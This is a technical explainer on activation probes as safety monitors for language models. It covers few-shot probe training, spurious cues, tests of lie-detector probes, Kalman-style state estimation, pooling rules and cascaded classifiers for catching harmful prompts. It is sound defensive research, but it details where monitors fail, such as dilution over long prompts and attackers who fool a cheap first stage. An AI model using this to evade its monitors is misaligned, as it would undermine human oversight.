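An operator who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal transcripts and only three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for a test of honesty under pressure). For the five best types of probe, using all the negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at 1% false positives rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC almost disappeared.

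The difference in means shows why extra negatives help and why the benefit is limited. Along any one direction, with variance σ² within each class, the estimated difference has an error variance of

σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With five examples of each class, this is 0.4σ². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2σ². Adding more negatives cannot reduce it below 0.2σ², because the five positives alone contribute that much.

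The probe also learns characteristics of the negatives' source. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to text messages, those trained with the extra negatives had lower recall at a 1% false positive rate than those trained without them. The gap was 3.1 points with few positive training examples and 5.9 points with more.

They also had a language model write more positive examples in the style of the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real ones would. At ten or twenty times the original number, the results got worse, probably because the probe began to detect the style of the synthetic examples.

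The word "reliable" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Spam is an easy concept for a current language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, and the honesty test used prompts that pressured the model to answer falsely. Neither test resembles a model that misbehaves rarely and tries to conceal it. An operator with only three positive examples also needs all of them for training and has none left for testing. The operator can then measure the false-alarm rate well but has almost no way of knowing the recall.

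### How a probe learns the wrong thing

Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes could use punctuation as a clue in a data set for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One autoencoder feature had an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The probes read the last token, which was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. An ordinary logistic regression had picked up the same clue. When they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, its highest scores were on punctuation. This check takes little compute and works for any linear probe.

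A probe can use a clue like this even when the real signal is strong enough on its own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for the linear classifier with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches that classifier if a linear boundary can separate the classes and training continues long enough.

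For example, suppose the first feature is the property and the second is a side clue. The positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first feature alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. But the side clue agrees with the label for the two examples nearest that boundary, so weighting both features equally raises the margin to 1.41. The largest-margin probe therefore uses equal weights, and it misclassifies a new positive at (1, −2) that the first feature alone would classify correctly.

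Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, on data that gave it no reason to rely on words such as "no" and "never". They then trained probes to detect those words and repeatedly removed the directions the probes found. If the probes had detected only negation, removing these directions would not have affected the classifier. Its accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tried, except zero.

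If the operator suspects a particular clue and can label it, Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score measures how much accuracy the probe loses by relying on it. The score compares the accuracy of two probes on examples where the clue and the property don't match. A is the accuracy of the probe being tested, and A* is that of a clean probe, trained on data in which the clue never varies. The score is |1 − A/A*|, so a probe with 60% accuracy where the clean one has 90% would score 0.33.

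A probe is less likely to rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the label if the training data also includes examples where that correlation is reversed. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text, so a probe trained on those statements might detect probable text instead of truth. In negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63. When a probe is trained on both sets, probability is much less useful for predicting truth.

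### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this on probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

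| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task but memorises far more. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

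Later work questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that was highly selective by other tests scored 74% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective. The paper concludes that success on the control task may not come from the probe alone, even though the labels are random.

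For a monitor, a more useful version of this control tests whether the probe relies on one specific clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when the experimenters copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. The probes with real labels beat those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

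A control can rule out a clue only if that clue still predicts the labels in the control. An ordinary shuffle of all the labels breaks the link between punctuation and label, so it would not have exposed the punctuation probe. The probe would have scored well on the real labels and near chance on the shuffled ones, and so would have looked selective.

### Eight lie detectors under test

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception this way. They rebuilt each probe from its published training data, so the scores are for the rebuilt probes, not the originals. They tested the probes on 8,916 replies from three open models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

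Most of the probes looked good at first, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true one followed a standard assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. The team then placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built data sets in which the false answer had a feature that the probes might be detecting instead of truth. In the compliance data set, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In another data set, examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one.

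These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
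| Nearly the same facts and instructions (principal components) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Stories in which a character has a motive to lie or be truthful | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Replies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The team's new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The training data explains much of the difference between the probes. When the honest and dishonest training examples shared a prompt, the probe's score barely fell on test examples that also shared one. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on examples whose system prompts revealed the label, and its score fell sharply. But the probes in the second and third rows had almost identical training data and scored 0.44 and 0.82 on the shared-prompt test, so the fitting method or the layer must matter too.

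Some of these may not be failures. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when it is playing a flat-earther on request. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information either way, and they accept that such replies are not clear cases of deception. Someone who wants to detect deception might prefer a probe that does not fire during role-play. The failure on the compliance test is harder to excuse, because a lie detector should not respond to brackets.

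Their new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. In those questions, the true answer is less likely and disobeys the prompt. The team points out that the probe's perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising. The shared-prompt test is less independent than it looks, because its false answers are also more likely and comply with the prompt. Probes probably also respond to other clues that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the special tests but only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

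The results are also all AUCs. The new probe scored exactly 0.976 with the shared prompt. If the readings were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, that AUC would mean catching about 68% of the false answers at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean catching about 30%. These figures also assume that one threshold suits every character. The team computed an AUC for each character separately and averaged them, so a probe whose readings all shifted upward for the medieval physician would score just as well, but a monitor with a single threshold would raise false alarms.

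## Estimating the state from successive readings

A single probe reading is noisy and omits every variable the probe does not measure. Later readings can help with both problems. Averaging several readings partly cancels noise that changes from token to token. Inferring an unmeasured variable from its effect on later readings requires a model of the system.

### Moving averages

The exponential moving average does without a model. It mixes each new reading y(t) into a running value s:

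s(t) = (1 − a) s(t−1) + a y(t)

With a = 0.2, and errors that are independent from one token to the next, the average s has a third of the standard deviation of a single reading. But s lags behind changes in the true value, and after a sudden jump it needs 11 tokens to cover 90% of the distance.

Probe errors are unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context. For example, a probe that responds to the topic of a passage will do so throughout the passage. If the errors at neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls geometrically with distance, the same average reduces the standard deviation by only 17% but still adds the same lag.

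In the two-variable example, if the unmeasured q starts at 2 and nobody pushes, p climbs from 0 to 2.47 in four steps, while the moving average reaches 1.16. The average also can't be used to predict that p will stop rising at the sixth step, because that depends on q, which isn't in the formula.

### The Luenberger observer

An observer runs a copy of the linear model alongside the real system and corrects the copy with each reading. The standard form carries the name of the engineer David Luenberger. Write x̂ for the estimated state. The model predicts a next state of A x̂ + B u and a present reading of C x̂, and the observer adds L times the amount by which the actual reading differs from the predicted one:

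x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C x̂(t))

With one sensor, L is a column of gains, one for each state variable. To see how the error e = x − x̂ behaves, subtract this equation from the true one, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t). The pushes cancel, and since y = C x,

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t)

The error decays to zero if every eigenvalue of A − LC has magnitude less than 1. If the system passes the rank test, the operator can choose L to place these eigenvalues anywhere.

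For the two-variable example, take L = (1.0, 0.36):

```
A − LC = [ 0.9 − 1.0    0.5 ]  =  [ −0.10   0.5 ]
         [    − 0.36    0.8 ]     [ −0.36   0.8 ]

λ² − 0.7λ + 0.1 = 0,  so λ = 0.5 or 0.2
```

As before, the operator knows p but believes that q starts at 1 when it starts at 2. The table compares the errors with those of the same model running without correction.

| Step | Error in p, no correction | Error in q, no correction | Error in p, observer | Error in q, observer |
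| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The first reading matches the prediction exactly, so the observer does not correct its estimate in the first step. The second reading is 0.5 higher than predicted. In this model only a larger q could have caused that, so the observer raises its estimate of q by 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the error falls to 0.46 instead of 0.64.

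Larger gains reduce the error faster. With L = (1.7, 1.28), both eigenvalues are zero and the error is gone after two steps. *An Efficient Data-Driven Framework for Linear Quadratic Output Feedback Control* (2025) points out that only zero eigenvalues remove the error completely. But L also multiplies the noise in the reading. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the error in q settles at 0.17 with the fast gains and 0.04 with the slower ones.

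### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the same loop with L chosen to make the expected squared error as small as possible. With a single variable that the sensor reads directly, the rule is simple. If the prediction has error variance P and the sensor has noise variance R, the best estimate moves from the prediction toward the reading by the fraction

k = P / (P + R)

Equal variances put the estimate halfway. For several variables and one sensor, P becomes a covariance matrix, and the filter updates both L and P at each step:

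L = A P Cᵀ / (C P Cᵀ + R)

P ← A P Aᵀ + Q − L (C P Cᵀ + R) Lᵀ

Q is the covariance of the disturbances to the state at each step that the model leaves out. In the two-variable example, if the disturbances to p and q are independent and have the same standard deviation as the sensor noise, the gains settle at about (0.78, 0.24). If the disturbances are a tenth as large, the gains fall to about (0.12, 0.02), because the model's predictions are then much more accurate than any one reading.

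The moving average is the steady-state Kalman filter for a variable that changes only by random steps. The weight a = 0.2 is right if the variance of those steps is 5% of the sensor's noise variance.

*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), which proposes a language-model layer based on the filter, explains that the noise terms stand for everything the model of the dynamics leaves out, not for randomness in language, so they apply even though a network's activations are fully determined once the text is fixed. An operator therefore has to estimate Q and R from data, by measuring how far off the predictions usually are.

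### Combining the estimate with a push

A controller can now act on q as well as p. In the example, the push

u = −0.9 p̂ − 0.5 q̂

would hold p at 0 if the estimates were right. Starting with the same error of 1 in q, the total deviation of p over all steps is 2.5, compared with 5 for the earlier rule that used the reading alone. If the operator had been right about q from the start, it would be 0. (With a sensor this accurate it is better to use the reading itself in place of p̂, which brings the 2.5 down to about 1.4.)

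The push does not appear in the error equation, so changing the controller does not affect the estimation error. With the controller u = −K x̂, the eigenvalues of the whole loop are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. In the example, they are 0 and 0.8 from the controller and 0.5 and 0.2 from the observer. This is the separation principle, which allows an engineer to design the controller as if the state were known, design the observer on its own, and connect the two. A stronger version, noted by Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, is that the best policy for a linear system with quadratic costs is a Kalman filter followed by linear state feedback.

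The principle assumes linear dynamics and an exactly known model, and optimality also requires Gaussian noise that is independent over time. The assumption of a known model may be the most fragile. If q stays at 2 but the observer's model has it shrinking by a fifth at each step, the estimate of q settles at 0.9 rather than 2. The operator can still detect that something is wrong, because the readings stay 0.5 above their predictions. When the model is wrong, the estimation error also depends on the state, which the pushes affect, so the two designs are no longer separate.

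A language model breaks all of these assumptions. Its Jacobian changes with the text. An extended Kalman filter handles this by recomputing A at each step, but doing so for a whole forward pass takes a lot of computation, and the result holds only for small deviations. The operator of an open network has its exact weights, but could therefore read any activation directly instead of estimating it. An observer would use a much smaller model of how a few probe readings change from token to token, and that model is unknown. An observer is more useful for estimating quantities outside the network, such as the condition of the machine an agent is working on.

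### Observers for learned systems

Engineers have built observers for neural networks for some time, mostly for networks that model a physical process. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019) does this for an LSTM, a recurrent network that controls its memory with gates. It adds correction gains to the gates and proves that the estimate converges if the real process behaves exactly like the network and the network meets a stability condition.

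In *Observer-based neural networks for flow estimation and control*, Déda, Dawson and colleagues (2025) replace every part of the Luenberger observer with a neural network. One network predicts the next state of a fluid, another predicts the sensor readings, and a third turns the actual and predicted readings into a correction. In a simulated flow past a cylinder, a few pressure sensors on the walls were enough to estimate velocities in the wake, and a neural controller used the estimates to control the flow. They tested only estimation on measurements of a turbulent flow, where combining poor sensor data with an imperfect model was more accurate than using either alone. They give no proof of convergence, and training the observer for the simulated flows required access to the full state.

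For language models, the closest proposal is by Kiruluta (2026), in *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry*. It treats the activation h at each token as an uncertain state and the token that follows as a noisy measurement of it. If s is the model's vector of probabilities for the next token, and e is a vector with a 1 for the token that actually came and 0 elsewhere, the correction is

h ← h + K (e − s)

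where K here is the Kalman gain. Kiruluta derives this by linearising the output layer and shows that errors shrink locally under an eigenvalue condition like the one above. The measurement is the emitted token, so no probe is involved.

That choice causes a problem when the model writes its own text. The model samples the token from s, which is determined by h, so e − s averages zero and the token adds no information about h that the network lacked. In text from outside, however, a surprising token is evidence that the model's predictions are off.

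The tests are much narrower than the derivation. Kiruluta trained a 6-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model with activation correction scored 88.4 on ordinary text, about the same as the 88.7 for a model trained with Adam, a standard method. On text with missing tokens and altered vocabulary, the gap was larger, 98.2 against 110.3. But the corrected model was also trained differently, and Kiruluta did not test it with the correction switched off. A model trained with another method that uses curvature scored 105.6 on the altered text without any correction, so part of the gain may come from training. Kiruluta acknowledges that nobody has tried the method at the scale of leading models.

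There is thus almost no evidence that a full observer, which models the dynamics and corrects its estimates with probe readings, works in a deployed language model. An operator who wants to use several readings can first try a simpler method, fitting a regression from the last ten or so readings to the quantity they want to estimate and checking whether it beats a moving average on held-out conversations.

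### Networks that learn to estimate

Such a regression can closely approximate the observer, because unrolling the observer equation turns the estimate into a weighted sum of past readings and pushes. In the two-variable example with L = (1.0, 0.36), the estimate of q puts a weight of 0.36 on the latest reading and −0.07, −0.09, −0.05 and −0.03 on the four before it. The weights on still older readings keep shrinking, so a short window loses very little.

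Sattar and colleagues prove that a network can learn these weights from data. Their network has two linear layers with a narrow hidden layer between them. It learns to predict the next few readings from a window of past readings and pushes, and its training data contains neither the state nor the matrices A, B and C. With enough data, the hidden layer matches the Kalman filter's estimates up to an invertible linear map. A linear probe could therefore recover the estimate of each state variable, even though a single hidden unit may mix several of them.

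The theorem assumes linear, observable dynamics that do not grow without bound, Gaussian noise, training that reaches the best possible fit and a hidden layer of exactly the right width. The match was close in simulations, with a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.999 or 0.998 for random systems with four state variables, about 0.995 for an underwater vehicle with eight and 0.98 for an aircraft with ten, where the worst variable scored 0.82. Finding the right width is less certain. The true width of four gave the lowest training loss, 0.618, but a width of seven gave 0.621, and this difference is much smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between individual runs.

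A language model's inputs are tokens, so the natural counterpart of the Kalman filter is Bayes' rule applied to a hidden Markov model (HMM). This is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. The filter's output is a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the present belief, as a row vector, and T is the matrix of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state while emitting the token that just came, the new belief is

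η′ = η T / (η T 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the start, each of the three positions in the pattern has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the next digit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and seeing it reveals the position from then on. The forecast for the next digit is 50–50 both before the first digit and after the second, although the beliefs about the position are different.

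Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes and fitted a linear regression from activations to the correct belief state. For one process with three hidden states, the final layer reproduced the predicted fractal pattern of beliefs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern disappeared. For a process that emits two random bits and then a bit showing whether they differ, no single layer represented the beliefs well, but all the layers together did, so probing one layer at a time would have missed them. The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the experiments did not test whether the network computes Bayes' rule.

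In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in six open language models not trained on these processes. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from an HMM and probed the last 5,000 positions. Across 40 HMMs, chosen because the models could predict them well, probes on the best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores are somewhat inflated, since probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. But for two of the four families of HMM, the activations predicted the belief state better than the correct next-letter probabilities did, so the models represented more than their next prediction.

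The experimenters then replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten tokens with one from a different sequence. The model's prediction followed the inserted belief, particularly when they intervened in the last third of the layers, while inserting a random belief did not move the prediction toward the same target. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) used a model with two HMMs to test how much the quality of a state estimate affects control. With the controller and actuator fixed, ten estimation methods ranked almost identically on estimation error and control error (a rank correlation of 0.95). Moving the target state closer to its desired value could also disturb another state that was meant to stay fixed.

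Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created text with a known hidden variable by steering a language model along one of eight directions as it wrote. The directions formed a ring, and the active direction switched to a neighbour about every 20 tokens. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. A probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the switching rule and the steered model's probabilities. The R² for the full belief state was 0.49.

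Most of that score does not depend on the dynamics. A second transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same test. The prediction step of an observer contributes knowledge of which switches are possible, and here that knowledge added about 0.08 to the score. The two models performed the same before the first switch, where that knowledge cannot help.

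### What the probe is reading

These results suggest that a probe on a language model may often read the model's own estimate of something in the world. One reading can then summarise a lot of earlier text, and the operator may get part of the benefit of an observer without building one. The recurrent network that Ger and Barak trained to stop a moving mass likewise learned to infer velocity from positions.

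Such a reading can be wrong even when the probe is accurate. If a user falsely claims to be a nurse and the model believes it, an accurate probe for the user's occupation will return "nurse". More training data for the probe would not help, because the error is in the model's estimate. Similarly, steering can change a model's estimate without changing what is being estimated. Balcells and colleagues changed what their models predicted, but the letters in the prompt and the process that produced them stayed the same.

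An estimate that already draws on the whole conversation tends to stay wrong for many tokens at a time, so the errors in successive readings are far from independent. A Kalman filter that assumes they are independent will count the same evidence repeatedly and underestimate the uncertainty. The operator can measure this dependence on labelled conversations by computing the correlation between the probe's errors at neighbouring tokens. Some of those conversations should contain misleading evidence, with one label for what is true and another for what a reader would conclude from the text, because the operator can tell which of the two the probe follows only when they differ.

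## Running a probe as a monitor

A probe returns a reading at every token, but the operator has to make one decision about the whole exchange (the user's prompt and the model's reply), such as whether to refuse it. Operators usually pool the readings into a single score and compare it with a threshold. Harmful exchanges are rare, so a monitor that runs on all traffic can have a low error rate and still produce mostly false alarms.

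### Pooling the readings

The simplest pooling rule is the mean, which works badly when the harmful content is a small part of a long text. Suppose the probe scores 100 harmful tokens at 5 each and all other tokens at −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the mean is 0.2. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for harmless text.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose readings on harmless text are independent across tokens and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3, a 500-token prompt has a 1.6% chance of causing a false alarm, and a million-token prompt will almost certainly cause one.

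As a compromise, the monitor can use a rolling window, averaging the scores over each run of, say, 10 consecutive tokens and taking the highest average. If errors at different tokens are independent, each average has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Even with the threshold lowered to 1, a harmless million-token prompt has about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a harmful passage that fills the window still scores 5. Real errors at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so averaging helps less in practice. The maximum of an exponential moving average works much the same way and needs only one stored number.

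An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

score = Σₜ exp(q · hₜ)(v · hₜ) / Σₜ exp(q · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, v reads the property and q sets the token's weight. The monitor can keep the two sums as running totals, so it never has to go back over earlier tokens (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The weighting reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token has 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens get 99.9% of the total weight in the 500-token prompt but only 23% in the million-token prompt.

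### Thresholds and base rates

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. An operator can set it by fixing the false-alarm rate on harmless text, or by giving each kind of error a weight and minimising the weighted total. The choice is partly a policy decision. In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses.

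A false-positive rate that sounds low may still be too high. Take a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate:

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Only one alarm in 54 is correct. Refusing every flagged request would block about 5,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones.

The operator can instead send the 5,095 cases to a second, more accurate classifier. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

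| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 5,000 |
| Flagged by both stages | 86 | 50 |

Now 63% of the alarms are correct. If the second classifier had run alone on all the traffic, it would have produced 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

This calculation assumes that the second stage's error rates hold on the cases the probe flags. Those cases are unusual, because the probe has already misclassified the harmless ones among them as harmful. If the second classifier often misclassifies them too, it might flag 20% of them instead of 1%, leaving 1,000 false alarms. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's error rates on cases that the first stage has flagged.

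The first threshold can be much lower in a cascade than in a monitor that refuses requests itself, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computation instead of causing a refusal. But the second classifier receives only the requests that the probe flags, so the five attacks that the probe misses in the example get through however good the second classifier is.

The system can also respond to an alarm by stopping a reply partway through, holding the case for a person to review, recording it without interrupting the user, or steering the model's activations.

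### What a cheap first stage saves

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), studied cascades of this kind at Anthropic. They write the average cost per exchange as

cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second stage. (Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the total.) If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second classifier costs as much as the main model itself, and 5% of traffic reaches it, the monitor adds 5.1% to the computing bill.

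The probes were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. Taking the maximum of a moving average instead made the probe better than a classifier that used 2% as much. A probe applied to a question appended to the prompt did about as well, but required processing extra tokens. Retraining only the model's last layer worked better than any probe, and slightly better than a separate classifier that used about 25% as much compute as the main model.

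With either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything, with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first screens out many harmless cases that the second would have flagged. An attacker who can fool the weaker first stage avoids the second entirely, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold against attackers who adapt to the probe, since nobody had attacked these probes directly.

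### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a layer halfway through the model, using only the prompt. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a probe trained on short prompts would work on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of code.

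The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts. Short attacks and ordinary short prompts appeared in all three. Multi-turn attacks and harmless questions that resemble attacks appeared only in the training and test sets, and long prompts and adversarial prompts appeared only in the test set. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starts, then used the validation set, which contained only short prompts, to choose both the best start and the threshold.

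The comparison of methods used a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on the harmless security questions. A rise of one percentage point in ordinary false alarms therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. In the million exchanges above, one point is 10,000 false alarms and ten points is ten attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, even though the weights seem to favour users heavily.

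The main results include the following error rates, in percent:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 2.21 |
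| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Attention with rolling windows (selected) | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Hard maximum | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
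| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 8.63 |

Dilution explains the two largest numbers in the table, the mean linear probe's 99.13% miss rate on long attacks and the plain attention probe's 87.88%. Both probes had caught most of the short attacks. The hard maximum and the moving average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged many harmless long prompts, because their thresholds came from texts with far fewer chances of a high reading. A hard-maximum probe with 20 heads (20 separate maxima added together) flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

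The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. The percentages for long attacks mostly fit a test set of 231 attacks, so 3.03% is probably seven misses. A test set of that size is enough to establish the gap between this probe and the attention probe, but not to rank the better probes.

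The attention probe could handle long prompts if it was trained on them, but that training took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, found probe designs that performed nearly as well without training on long prompts. It tried about 2,500 designs and rediscovered the hard maximum early on. But it used some long prompts to score the designs, so its result is not purely generalisation from short text.

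The paper's weighted errors match its separate error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%. Kramár and colleagues also write that one version of the rolling-window probe outperformed all the language models, but in their table Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe. The probes' advantage is their cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

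The error bars are wide. A probe's error bar shows how much its result might change with another 100 random starts, while the error bar for Flash, a language model, reflects the limited number of test prompts. When the team resampled the random starts, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time but beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time, so it is unclear whether the selected probe or AlphaEvolve's design is better.

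The rolling window may also be unnecessary when text length does not change. The plain attention probe was among the best on 12 ordinary classification tasks with Google's Gemma 2 9B, where training and test data came from the same source.

### Deferring only the uncertain cases

The cascade in the Gemini study has two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to Flash. To place the thresholds, the operator can start by sending every prompt to Flash, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per Flash call saved.

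The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and did better than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3%. The paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would require sending Flash no more than 2% of prompts, if those prompts are of average length. The saving is large at any of these shares. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because the intervals overlap and the team traced the cost curve by varying the thresholds on the test data.

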